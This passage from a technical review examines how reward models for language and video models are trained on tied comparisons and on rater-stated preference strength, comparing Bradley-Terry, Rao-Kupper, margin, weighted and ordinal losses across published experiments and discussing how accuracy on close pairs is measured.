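Liu, Ge and Zhu ran a simulation with known scores and labeled pairs according to the Rao-Kupper model. A reward model that used the tie labels estimated the gaps between scores more accurately than one trained with a random winner in place of each tie. Its average error was smaller by 0.02 when θ was 2 and by 0.035 when θ was 10. This confirms the direction of the effect under ideal conditions, since the simulated raters match the model's assumptions by design.

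### Experiments with DPO

Liu, Ge and Zhu then tried to correct for the shrinkage in HH-RLHF, which has no tie labels. They trained a very small language model with DPO and adjusted the score differences during training. Its accuracy on test pairs was 53.3% without the correction and 60.4% with θ = 5. All four accuracies in this test are multiples of 1/240, which suggests the test used only 240 pairs. That would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

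The correction may also not work for the reason given. To recover the true gap, the loss should shrink the model's score difference, but the algorithm as described enlarges it. For a true gap of 2 with θ = 5, ordinary training would estimate the gap at 1.30, and the algorithm would estimate it at 0.78. A larger policy trained with the correction beat one trained with standard DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2.

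Their other experiment did use tie labels, which came from AI models. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 labeled 3,553, so the number of ties depended heavily on the judge. The researchers then trained policies on sets with different shares of ties, using either standard DPO or a version with the Rao-Kupper model. The AI model that had not supplied the labels judged the results. The Rao-Kupper version did better as the share of ties rose, and its win rate was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties.

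That last result doesn't show that the policy trained on ties learned anything from them. A policy that starts at the reference model and trains only on ties should hardly change, because its score differences start at zero, where a tie has no effect. More likely, standard DPO made its policy worse by learning from arbitrary winners, which is a good reason not to pick winners for ties.

Chen and colleagues tested two versions of DPO, one with the Rao-Kupper model and one with Davidson's, on translation and summarization. For Chinese to English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They treated the best and worst translations as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They built a smaller set for French in the same way. For summaries, they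 trained a DPO policy on all the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, then treated the pair with the smallest score difference for each post as a tie.

Adding these ties to standard DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring output as the winner, produced worse policies than training on clear pairs alone. Adding them with either tie model produced policies that were about as good as those trained on clear pairs alone and had drifted less from the reference model. Less drift can be useful because a policy that stays near its starting point is less likely to lose other abilities.

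A DPO policy also assigns scores, so Chen and colleagues could test it as a reward model. They used it to classify 3,980 clear pairs and 3,980 ties held out from training. The table gives the results with the Rao-Kupper formula and the weakest drift penalty they tried.

| Training | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
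| Standard DPO, clear pairs and ties | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear pairs and ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

The policy trained only on clear pairs was far too confident about ties. Its score differences between tied outputs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. A difference of 13 implies near certainty that one output is better, even though BLEURT rated the two almost the same.

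Chen and colleagues looked only at the difference in BLEURT scores, so the tied translations could be equally good or equally bad. BLEURT also supplied the training labels and measured the final translations, so the translation results depend heavily on one automatic measure. Both papers on DPO list the lack of human tie labels as a limitation.

### Experiments with separate reward models

Liu and colleagues had professional raters compare 182,000 pairs of videos made by 12 AI models to train their video reward model. For each pair, the raters chose a winner or a tie separately for visual quality, motion, and how well the videos matched the prompt. The researchers trained one reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and another with the Rao-Kupper loss and θ = 5, keeping everything else the same.

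The Bradley-Terry model often gave clearly different scores to videos that raters had called tied. The Rao-Kupper model put most ties near a difference of zero and kept large differences for clear wins. This is the most direct evidence that a tie-aware reward model learns what human raters mean by a tie. But the comparison only charts score differences, so it doesn't show whether the Rao-Kupper model also picks the right winner more often. Liu and colleagues warn that even with tie labels, their final model can give high scores to videos that people consider worse.

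*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same loss and the same θ for a newer video reward model. The new model matched human labels on 72.2% of the test pairs from Liu and colleagues when ties counted and 86.6% when they didn't, compared with 61.3% and 73.6% for the earlier model. But it also had a much larger base model and different training data, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test it without the tie loss. Their main training formula doesn't include a term for ties either, so we can learn little from the improvement about the value of training on ties.

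*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether ties help the policy. People passed or failed individual videos based on faults such as deformed bodies and impossible physics. A passing video paired with a failing one counted as a win, and two passing videos counted as a tie with a soft label of 0.5. The researchers then trained the video generator HunyuanVideo against a reward model trained with these ties and against one trained without them. The table shows the reward models' accuracy and two automatic scores for the resulting videos, where higher is better.

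| | Reward model accuracy | Human figures | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Reward model without ties | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Reward model with ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the score for human figures improved about twice as much with ties as without. Lian and colleagues attribute this to how the generator learns. The generator makes several videos for a prompt and learns from how far each one's score is above or below the group's average. Without ties, nothing in training stops a reward model from scoring one good video far above another because of an irrelevant feature, and the generator then learns to produce that feature. Training on ties between passing videos reduces these score differences. The motion score comes from Liu and colleagues' reward model, so it doesn't directly measure what people prefer.

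Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, created ties without any raters. They took two answers to one question and paired them with an unrelated question. Two answers about a peace treaty, for example, are equally useless to someone who asks how to bake bread, even if one is longer and better formatted. A soft label of 0.5 on such pairs trains the reward model not to give credit for length or formatting alone. (The printed formula has a sign reversed and would push the scores apart, but the text makes the 0.5 target clear.)

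The training data also included pairs in which an AI model had improved or worsened one aspect of an answer, such as its accuracy. With both ties and these edited pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model scored 85.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 79.1% for ordinary training. Ties can account for only part of that gain. In a separate comparison, adding ties to the edited pairs gave better results than the edited pairs alone, whether the ties used unrelated questions, paraphrases of one answer, or answers rewritten to match another answer's content.

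The experiments thus measure different things, and several don't isolate the effect of ties.

| Experiment | Source of the ties | Reward model accuracy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ge and Zhu, AI-labeled ties | Two AI models | Not measured | Better than DPO with many ties |
| Chen and colleagues | Automatic scores | Better at identifying ties | Similar quality, less drift |
| Liu and colleagues | Human raters | Ties scored closer together | Effect of ties not isolated |
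| Cheng and colleagues | Human scores | Effect of ties not isolated | Effect of ties not isolated |
| Lian and colleagues | Two passing videos | Almost unchanged | Better |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Unrelated questions and rewrites | Better | No policy trained |

None of these experiments compares a soft label with a tie model on the same ties. For close pairs, the two methods have similar effects on the scores, so a soft label is a reasonable first choice. A tie model is worth the extra work if the developer also wants to predict ties, or if raters report so many ties that a soft label would noticeably shrink the gaps between scores.

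### When a tie doesn't mean equal quality

Soft labels and tie models both treat a tie as a sign that the two outputs are about equally good. Raters may instead mean that both are bad, that the question was too easy to separate them, or that they couldn't tell which was better.

Lian and colleagues raise the first problem, objecting that Liu and colleagues train on all ties, including those between two bad videos. Two videos may both fail because of deformed bodies, even though one shows a hand with six fingers and the other a person with no face. A reward model that learns to score them equally will be worse at telling a small fault from a large one, and a policy that still makes many mistakes needs that distinction. Lian and colleagues therefore make ties only from passing videos, though in their main experiments they don't test the effect of including failing pairs.

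The objection is stronger for their own data than for the data they criticize. Their raters judged each video alone, so nobody said that two failing videos were equally bad. Liu and colleagues' raters saw both videos and chose a tie, so they at least compared them directly. A "both are bad" vote on Chatbot Arena is closer to the first case, because the voter rejects both answers without comparing them.

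Two passing videos may also differ in quality. Liu and colleagues note that raters can often see a difference between two videos with the same score. Treating all passing outputs as equal may be acceptable while the main goal is to remove obvious faults. But once most of a policy's outputs pass, treating them as equal trains the reward model to ignore the remaining differences in quality, where the policy could still improve.

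Cheng and colleagues avoid ties between two bad videos by requiring at least one video in each pair to be acceptable in every respect. But their ties can still hide real differences. Raters scored each video from 1 to 3 on three qualities, and the researchers added the scores, giving double weight to motion and to following the prompt. They counted totals no more than one point apart as a tie. A video that is one level better in motion and one level worse at following the prompt therefore ties with the other video, although no rater would confuse the two. Liu and colleagues preserved this information by collecting a separate label for each quality.

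Ties on easy questions are less of a problem. If two answers to a simple arithmetic question are both correct, they are about equally good, and a tie correctly trains the reward model to ignore differences in wording. The main drawback is wasted effort, since two nearly identical answers would get nearly identical scores anyway. A single θ or ν may also fit poorly if raters call far more ties on easy questions than on others.

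"Cannot tell" ties distort the reward model most. Suppose one of two medical answers recommends a dangerous dose, and the quality gap is 2. Half the raters don't know the correct dose and call a tie, while the other half pick the better answer 88% of the time. If the developer discards the ties, the reward model can still learn a gap of 2 from the remaining votes. If the developer uses soft labels, counting each tie as 0.5, the average label is only 0.69. That corresponds to a gap of 0.8, so the model learns to penalize the dangerous dose too little.

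A developer can prevent most of these errors by recording "both are bad" and "can't tell" separately and by using soft labels only for ties between two good outputs.

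## Training on how strongly raters prefer an output

Many developers ask raters how much better one output is than the other, on a scale from a tie to "much better". The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only which output the rater preferred, so a strong preference and a slight one produce the same label. A developer who wants the reward model to learn from preference strength has to change the loss.

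### The margin loss

The oldest method for language models, which Touvron and colleagues used for Llama 2, subtracts a required margin *m* from the difference between the two scores:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

The margin is larger when the rater states a stronger preference. Suppose a rater calls one output much better, the developer has set the margin for that answer at 3, and the reward model scores the preferred output 2 points higher than the other. Without a margin, the loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13, and training on the pair would change the model little. With the margin, the loss is −log σ(2 − 3), or 1.31, the same as if there were no margin and the model had scored the preferred output 1 point lower than the other. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, and the slope of the loss is about six times as steep as it would be without the margin.

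| Current score gap | Loss without a margin | Loss with a margin of 3 | Push without a margin | Push with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 3.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Training continues to widen the gap after it reaches the margin. At a gap of 3, the push is still 0.50, as strong as for a pair with equal scores and no margin. With the margin, a pair has as little influence at a gap of 5 as it would have at a gap of 2 without it.

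Adding a margin also means that the difference between two scores no longer gives the probability that raters prefer one output. If raters choose the better output 88% of the time, training with the ordinary loss settles at a score gap of 2. If the same raters always describe their choice as "much better" and the margin is 3, the gap settles at about 4.9, which under the Bradley-Terry formula would mean that more than 99% of raters prefer the better output. The better output still scores higher.

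### What the margin did for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues tested the method on their helpfulness reward model with two sets of margins. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0, in order from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". The table shows accuracy on test pairs, grouped by how strongly raters said they preferred one output.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
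|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. On the closest pairs, accuracy was 54.5% with no margin, 55.0% with the small margin and 54.3% with the large one.

These differences are small. Meta set aside 1,000 pairs from each weekly batch for testing, and even an average over all 14 batches would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Comparing models on the same pairs is more precise, so the gain on clear pairs is probably real, but the fall on the closest pairs may not be.

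If the fall is real, it must come from the other pairs, because the closest pairs have a margin of 0 in both versions and so have the ordinary loss. Larger margins keep clear pairs influential long after the model has learned to rank them, so the model adjusts less to the close ones.

Touvron and colleagues also found that the margin pushed scores toward the extremes until they split into two clusters, and that the larger margin made the split more pronounced. They warn that this could affect the next stage, reinforcement learning, because its algorithms can be sensitive to changes in how scores are distributed.

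If all the gaps between scores were stretched evenly, a stronger drift penalty could offset the change, but clustered scores are harder to correct. Two good outputs in the upper cluster may have nearly the same score, in which case the policy gains little by moving to the better one.

Touvron and colleagues considered accuracy on distinct pairs the most important for improving Llama 2, which would justify using the margin. Their view is harder to defend once most of the policy's outputs are good.

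### Why Meta removed it for Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta removed the margin from the loss and kept the rest, because the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta published no figures for this.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning preference strength, helps explain why more data might make a margin unnecessary. Ordinary labels already reflect how strong a preference is, because raters choose the better output more consistently when the difference is large. A reward model trained to predict those choices has to learn how often each kind of output wins, and therefore how far apart their scores should be.

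Such an estimate becomes more precise with more labels. For a gap of 2, the standard error is about 1.0 with ten ordinary labels on comparable pairs and 0.1 with a thousand. A single rating of "much better" gives information about the size of the gap, which is valuable when there are only ten labels but almost redundant when there are a thousand.

Meta had also dropped the two weakest levels of preference before training, so a margin could have separated only the two that remained.

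### Weighting pairs by strength

Researchers at Nvidia proposed another way to use strength in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They multiply the loss by the stated strength instead of subtracting a margin inside it:

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

With *m* set to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", this has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times in the data. The two methods strengthen training on different pairs. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the scores apart when a rater has chosen "much better".

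| How the model currently scores the pair | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output ahead by 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Equal scores | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Preferred output behind by 2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2.64 |

The margin adds most to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. It adds almost nothing to pairs the model ranks wrongly, because the push on those is already close to its maximum of 1. The weight adds most to the wrongly ranked pairs. The Nvidia researchers make a similar point using the losses. When the rater said "much better" and the preferred output is ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. When the preferred output is behind by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the weighted loss is 9.15.

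They suggest that a high loss on a correctly ranked pair could lead the model away from its correct answer. But the margin loss always pushes that pair's scores further in the right direction, so widening the gap could disturb only the order of other pairs.

Weighting also distorts the scores less. If everyone who compares a pair states the same strength, the weight multiplies both sides' loss terms equally, and the score gap for an 88% preference stays at 2. The gap widens only when the two sides state different strengths. If the 88% say "much better" and the other 12% say "slightly better", the gap that minimizes the loss is 3.1.

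The researchers expect weighting to be more robust to labeling errors, because raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, which count least. But a wrong "much better" label does three times the damage, so a developer who weights by strength should have someone recheck strong preferences that the reward model's scores contradict.

### A comparison on the same data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the three losses on identical pairs. Three to five raters judged most pairs, choosing one of six ratings from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" or saying that neither response was valid. The researchers left out a tie option so that raters would look harder for differences. The guidelines linked each rating to a type of fault. For example, if only one response was correct, it was "much better". If the responses were otherwise equal, raters had to prefer the shorter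 one, and a reward model can also learn this rule.

Cleaning the data removed many of the close pairs. For each pair, the researchers took the three most similar ratings, averaged them on a scale from −3 to 3, and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs for which even those three ratings were more than two points apart. They also dropped pairs with a rounded average of 0, which made up 22% of the samples. This rule excludes, for example, a pair where two raters slightly preferred one output and the third slightly preferred the other. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation.

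Chance-corrected agreement on strength and direction together, with larger disagreements penalized more, was 0.49 in the raw ratings and 0.88 after cleaning. Dropping the ratings that disagree is bound to raise agreement, so the 0.88 is weak evidence of how consistent the raters were. The 0.49 is a better guide to how reliable a developer can expect a single strength label to be.

The researchers then trained two sets of reward models from Llama 3.1 70B, one directly and the other from a model that had already been trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They tested both sets on RewardBench, which includes a part called Chat-Hard where both responses are fairly good.

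| Loss | Direct: overall | Direct: Chat-Hard | After ratings: overall | After ratings: Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 80.3 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 78.5 | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Weighted | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Weighting scored highest in both settings, by 0.7 to 1.2 points overall and by more on Chat-Hard. Adding a margin to the loss gave no consistent benefit. Overall scores have a margin of error of about 1 point, and the researchers reported only the checkpoint with the highest RewardBench score for each loss, which can raise the scores by chance. But weighting led in both settings, and every loss had the same chance to benefit from this selection.

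The choice of loss made little difference when the researchers skipped the reward model and trained policies with DPO. Adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% with the ordinary loss, 41.1% with the margin and 41.0% with weighting, with standard errors of about 1.7 points.

Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as using preference strength. With the weighted loss, restoring the pairs whose ratings varied widely lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, the same score as the ordinary loss on clean data. Using all the ratings instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

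### Margins without strength labels

Some developers use margins without ratings of preference strength. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared eight losses on about 80,000 pairs in *Skywork-Reward*, and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss had the highest RewardBench score, at 93.8. A hinge loss, which pushes two scores apart only until they differ by a fixed amount, scored 93.3. A squared-error loss that aims for the same gap in every pair scored 92.3, because it also pulls scores together when one output is far better.

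The lowest score, 87.6, came from a loss that trains the model to rate every preferred output above zero and every rejected one below zero. This loss is a poor fit for pairs of good outputs, because it trains the model to rate the slightly worse one as bad.

This comparison is sometimes a reason not to use margins, but it tests only fixed margins, the same for every pair, and not margins based on what raters report. The differences between the best-scoring losses are also small. When Liu and colleagues retrained the same model after removing about 5,000 prompts that might overlap with RewardBench, its score changed by 0.5 points, as much as the gap between the ordinary loss and the hinge loss. Nearly three quarters of the pairs consisted of the best and worst of five outputs, as scored by another reward model, so the outputs in most pairs probably differed widely in quality.

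Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, tried two substitutes for human strength ratings. For the first, they had GPT-4 rate part of the HH-RLHF data on a four-level scale like Llama 2's, then trained with margins based on those ratings. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the ordinary test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had rated.

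Their second method needs no ratings. It computes the average score gap for each group of pairs that the model processes together. Pairs with a gap below the average get that average as a margin, while the others keep the ordinary loss. Across five reward models and six datasets, accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons. The average gain was 2.1 points for the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, and 0.4 points for the largest, with 7 billion. The gain didn't shrink steadily as model size increased, but it was clearly smallest for the strongest model.

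These gains are not evidence for training on preference strength. Llama 2's scheme gives the closest pairs no margin, but Qin and colleagues' scheme gives one to the pairs with the smallest score gaps, whether those pairs are hard to learn, wrongly labeled or truly close. Qin and colleagues also treat wider score gaps as a sign of a better reward model, but a margin is designed to widen them. Wang and colleagues estimated strength more carefully, by averaging over ten reward models.

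### Treating strength as an ordered answer

A developer who uses margins or weights has to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". *Ordinal regression* estimates this from the data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models trained on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, whose strength labels run from −3 to 3. The paper also compares ordinal regression with margins, weights and soft labels.

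The idea extends the Rao-Kupper model of ties by adding more thresholds, so that each range of perceived gaps corresponds to a different answer. Suppose raters must choose a winner, and they call it "slightly better" when they perceive a gap below 1, "better" between 1 and 2, and "much better" above 2. If the true gap is 2, 50% of raters will call the better output "much better," 23% will call it "better," 15% will call it "slightly better," and 12% will prefer the other output.

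Training adjusts the thresholds along with the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tests both symmetric thresholds, which are the same whichever output wins, and asymmetric ones. Asymmetric thresholds could account for a tendency such as the HelpSteer2 raters' slight preference for the second output.

Ordinal regression differs most from the other methods when a rater states a slight preference. The table shows each loss's effect on a pair whose preferred output is already ahead by 2. The soft labels are 0.6 for a slight preference and 0.9 for a strong one.

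| Method | Rater says "slightly better" | Rater says "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Apart, 0.12 | Apart, 0.12 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | Apart, 0.27 | Apart, 0.73 |
| Weight of 1 or 3 | Apart, 0.12 | Apart, 0.36 |
| Soft label of 0.6 or 0.9 | Together, 0.28 | Apart, 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | Together, 0.61 | Apart, 0.50 |

If the loss uses a margin or a weight, a slight preference still pushes the two outputs' scores further apart, however wide the gap already is. Ordinal regression and soft labels instead treat "slightly better" as evidence that the gap is small. This helps developers with many close pairs because it discourages the model from giving similar outputs very different scores.

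If one rater's "slightly better" is another's "much better", a shared set of thresholds will fit neither, and the developer needs separate thresholds for each rater or an average over several raters. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the scale by deriving margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. Raters don't have to decide what "much better" means, but each judgment involves two pairs, and so up to four outputs.

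### Ordered ratings for single outputs

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordered scale on the outputs instead of on the preference. Its reward model gives each output a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that output A beats output B is the probability that A's rating is higher:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_A(s) \sum_{t<s} p_B(t)$$

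If output A is equally likely to deserve a 6 or a 7, and output B a 5 or a 6, A's rating is higher 75% of the time and the ratings are equal 25% of the time. Training raises the probability that the preferred output's rating is higher, so a tie counts as a failure. Two excellent outputs therefore can't both be rated 9 with certainty, and training on a close pair still lowers the rating of one of them.

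The researchers limit this by labeling the quality of each output. Good outputs belong in the range 7 to 9, normal ones in 4 to 6 and bad ones in 1 to 3. When a rater prefers one good output to another, the model learns to rank both within the top range instead of treating the second as poor. Unlike a strength scale alone, these labels record both how far apart two outputs are and whether either is good.

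The clearest test of the method used role-playing conversations. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,000 examples with quality labels, either alone or mixed with an equal number of general pairs without those labels. The test had 500 questions with five to ten answers each. The table shows accuracy on pairs and how often the model's top-scoring answer was a good one.

| Method | Role-play data: pairs | Role-play data: top answer good | Mixed data: pairs | Mixed data: top answer good |
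|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 48.6% | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 71.0% | 49.3% | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordered ratings | 71.3% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordered ratings and quality labels | 72.1% | 50.7% | 75.8% | 55.8% |

Without quality labels, ordered ratings did about as well as a margin. Adding the labels improved every figure by only 1 or 2 points, and 500 questions are too few to measure such small differences precisely.

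The results were less consistent when an AI model supplied the quality labels and people made only simple corrections. Across four model sizes, accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a test with checkable answers but fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points on RewardBench. The researchers blame noise in the labels, which fits the effect of label cleaning in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

Quality labels also split the scores. The researchers picked 100 clearly good answers and 100 clearly bad ones, and the labels moved the good answers' scores into the range 7 to 9 and the bad answers' scores into the range 1 to 3. This resembles the two clusters in Llama 2's scores, but here the split is correct because the answers did fall into two groups. A developer who sees clusters should check a sample of outputs from the middle of the quality range. If people find those outputs mediocre but the reward model scores them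 as excellent or terrible, the loss has stretched the scores too far.

### When strength labels are worth using

In the ordinal model with thresholds at 1 and 2, a strength label with six possible answers carries 2.7 times as much information as a plain choice about a gap of 2, but only 1.3 times as much about a gap of 0.2. When the gap is large, the stated strength helps show its size, which the winner alone can't do. The label adds less in a close pair because both the winner and the stated strength depend mostly on the rater's error.

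This matches Llama 2's results, in which the margin helped on clear pairs and made almost no difference on the closest ones. The better Chat-Hard scores in *HelpSteer2-Preference* don't necessarily conflict with this, because that gain came from weighting rather than a margin, and the researchers had removed the closest pairs from the training data and averaged several ratings for each of the rest.

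Strength labels are therefore most useful in a small dataset with several ratings per pair, when the reward model still confuses serious faults with minor ones. A weighted loss is a sensible first choice there, since it takes one extra multiplication and did better than a margin in the only direct comparison on human labels described here. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, the benefit is probably smaller, so it makes sense to test either method against the ordinary loss before adopting it.

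Weighting, like filtering, gives the reward model less training signal about fine differences, which is a drawback when the aim is to rank two good outputs. In the later batch from the earlier example, 60% of the pairs have a gap of 0.2, 30% a gap of 1 and 10% a gap of 2. If raters call these slightly better, better and much better, weights of 1, 2 and 3 reduce the closest pairs' share of the total weight from 60% to 40% and double the widest pairs' share from 10% to 20%.

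Such a developer can still collect strength labels and use them in ordinal regression, which keeps close pairs at full weight and treats a slight preference as evidence that the gap in quality is small. The developer can also use the labels to choose close pairs for a specialist to judge again.

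## Measuring a reward model when the test pairs are close

Developers usually compare training methods by reward model accuracy, which depends on the test pairs as well as the model. For example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained for Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 96.4% on RewardBench. The same model scored 84.1% on a harder successor, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *RewardBench 2*. It scored 77.3% on a test that Frick, Li and colleagues, in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, made from 16,038 Chatbot Arena pairs with human votes.

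The lowest of these figures may not be the worst result. Most of RewardBench 2 requires picking the best of four outputs, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. Arena votes are noisy, and experts who rejudged some Arena comparisons agreed with the voters only 73% to 83% of the time. If those comparisons are typical, 77.3% is about what an expert would score.

### Llama 2's accuracy by preference strength

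Touvron and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and reported how accurate each was at every level of preference strength that raters stated.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model on safety pairs | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

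The safety model was more accurate at every level, by as much as 13.6 points, but the averages differ by only 1.3 points. The safety test set must have contained more close pairs, because any mix of levels that gives the helpfulness model an average of 63.2% would give the safety model 68% or 69%.

The same thing can happen to a single reward model over time. Suppose a developer tests the helpfulness model on an early batch and a later one, and its accuracy at each level stays the same.

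| Stated preference | Accuracy | Share of early pairs | Share of later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 35% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 20% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | | 68.9% | 61.7% |

Average accuracy falls by 7 points, though the model hasn't changed. A new model that was 5 points more accurate at every level would score 66.7% on the later batch and still seem worse than the old model did on the early batch.

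Measuring accuracy at each level of stated preference strength has a weakness, because stated strength reflects how reliable the label is as well as how close the pair is. In the ordinal model with thresholds at 1 and 2, suppose that every pair has a quality gap of 2. Raters who say "much better" pick the better output 97% of the time, and those who say "slightly better" do so only 68% of the time. A perfect reward model's accuracy would therefore differ by 29 percentage points between the two levels, although all the pairs are equally close. A developer can avoid this problem by taking the preference strength from one rater and the test label from another.

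### Which pairs matter most

Touvron and colleagues claim that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most. They report no experiment that tests this, but a good argument for it is that ranking two outputs in the wrong order does more harm when one is much better than the other.

How much more depends on how common each kind of pair is. Suppose a reward model puts the worse output first in 10% of pairs with a quality gap of 2, 20% of pairs with a gap of 1, and 40% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. For each kind, the average quality lost per pair is the error rate times the gap. The last two columns apply these losses to the early and later batches that the same raters judged in the earlier example.

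| Quality gap | Wrong order | Quality lost per pair | Share of early batch's loss | Share of later batch's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0.20 | 57% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 34% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.08 | 9% | 38% |

Clear pairs cause most of the loss in the early batch, so the claim makes sense for a policy that still makes large mistakes. In the later batch, the closest pairs cause more than twice as much loss as the clearest ones.

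Llama 2's training also required the reward model to choose between outputs of similar quality. For most of the project, Meta sampled several outputs for each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the policy on it. If the quality of ten outputs follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second best is only 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 between two outputs picked at random. A reward model that ranks clear pairs well will avoid choosing poor outputs, but it has to rank close pairs well to find the best one.

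Malik and colleagues found that improvements in a reward model carry over to the policy only up to a point. Touvron and colleagues had expected any improvement to carry over directly, if nothing else changed. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with reinforcement learning against 17 reward models. Nine of these came from the same model family as the policy, had learned from similar prompts, and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2. The resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on a set of standard tests, up from 54.1 before training. The lowest-scoring of the nine reward models produced a slightly better policy than the highest-scoring one.

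Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies. A reward model from a different family also produced a worse policy, despite scoring 72.9 on RewardBench 2; it raised the policy's average only to 54.5. A benchmark score can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but it is a poor guide for choosing between decent ones for reinforcement learning.

### Accuracy among good outputs

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers tested whether reward models are less accurate when both outputs are good. They used only pairs in which both outputs scored above a threshold, and accuracy dropped as they raised the threshold. They suggest three reasons: sophisticated outputs may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few very good outputs, and two outputs with high scores tend to have similar scores.

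The third reason would lower accuracy even if the model judged good outputs just as well as poor ones. If scores are normally distributed, requiring both outputs to be above average reduces the typical gap between their scores from 1.13 to 0.66 standard deviations.

A developer can separate this effect from the other two by checking calibration. A reward model is well calibrated if raters prefer the higher-scoring output as often as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, such as 73% of the time for a score difference of 1. The Anthropic researchers found that models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated over the whole test set. A developer could run the same check on only pairs of high-scoring outputs. If raters still prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time when the difference is 1, the narrower range of scores explains the drop in accuracy. If they prefer it only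 60% of the time, the model is worse at judging good outputs.

The researchers concluded that further training would bring diminishing returns once the policy's scores were high enough. They also saw the result as a reason to keep collecting comparisons of the latest policy's outputs.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 outputs and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human judgments with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to the output.

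When Jiang and colleagues kept only outputs or pairs of similar quality, or only those that people disagreed about most, the reward models' scores matched human judgments less well. They conclude that reward models give different scores to outputs that people like equally, so training favors one of them without good reason.

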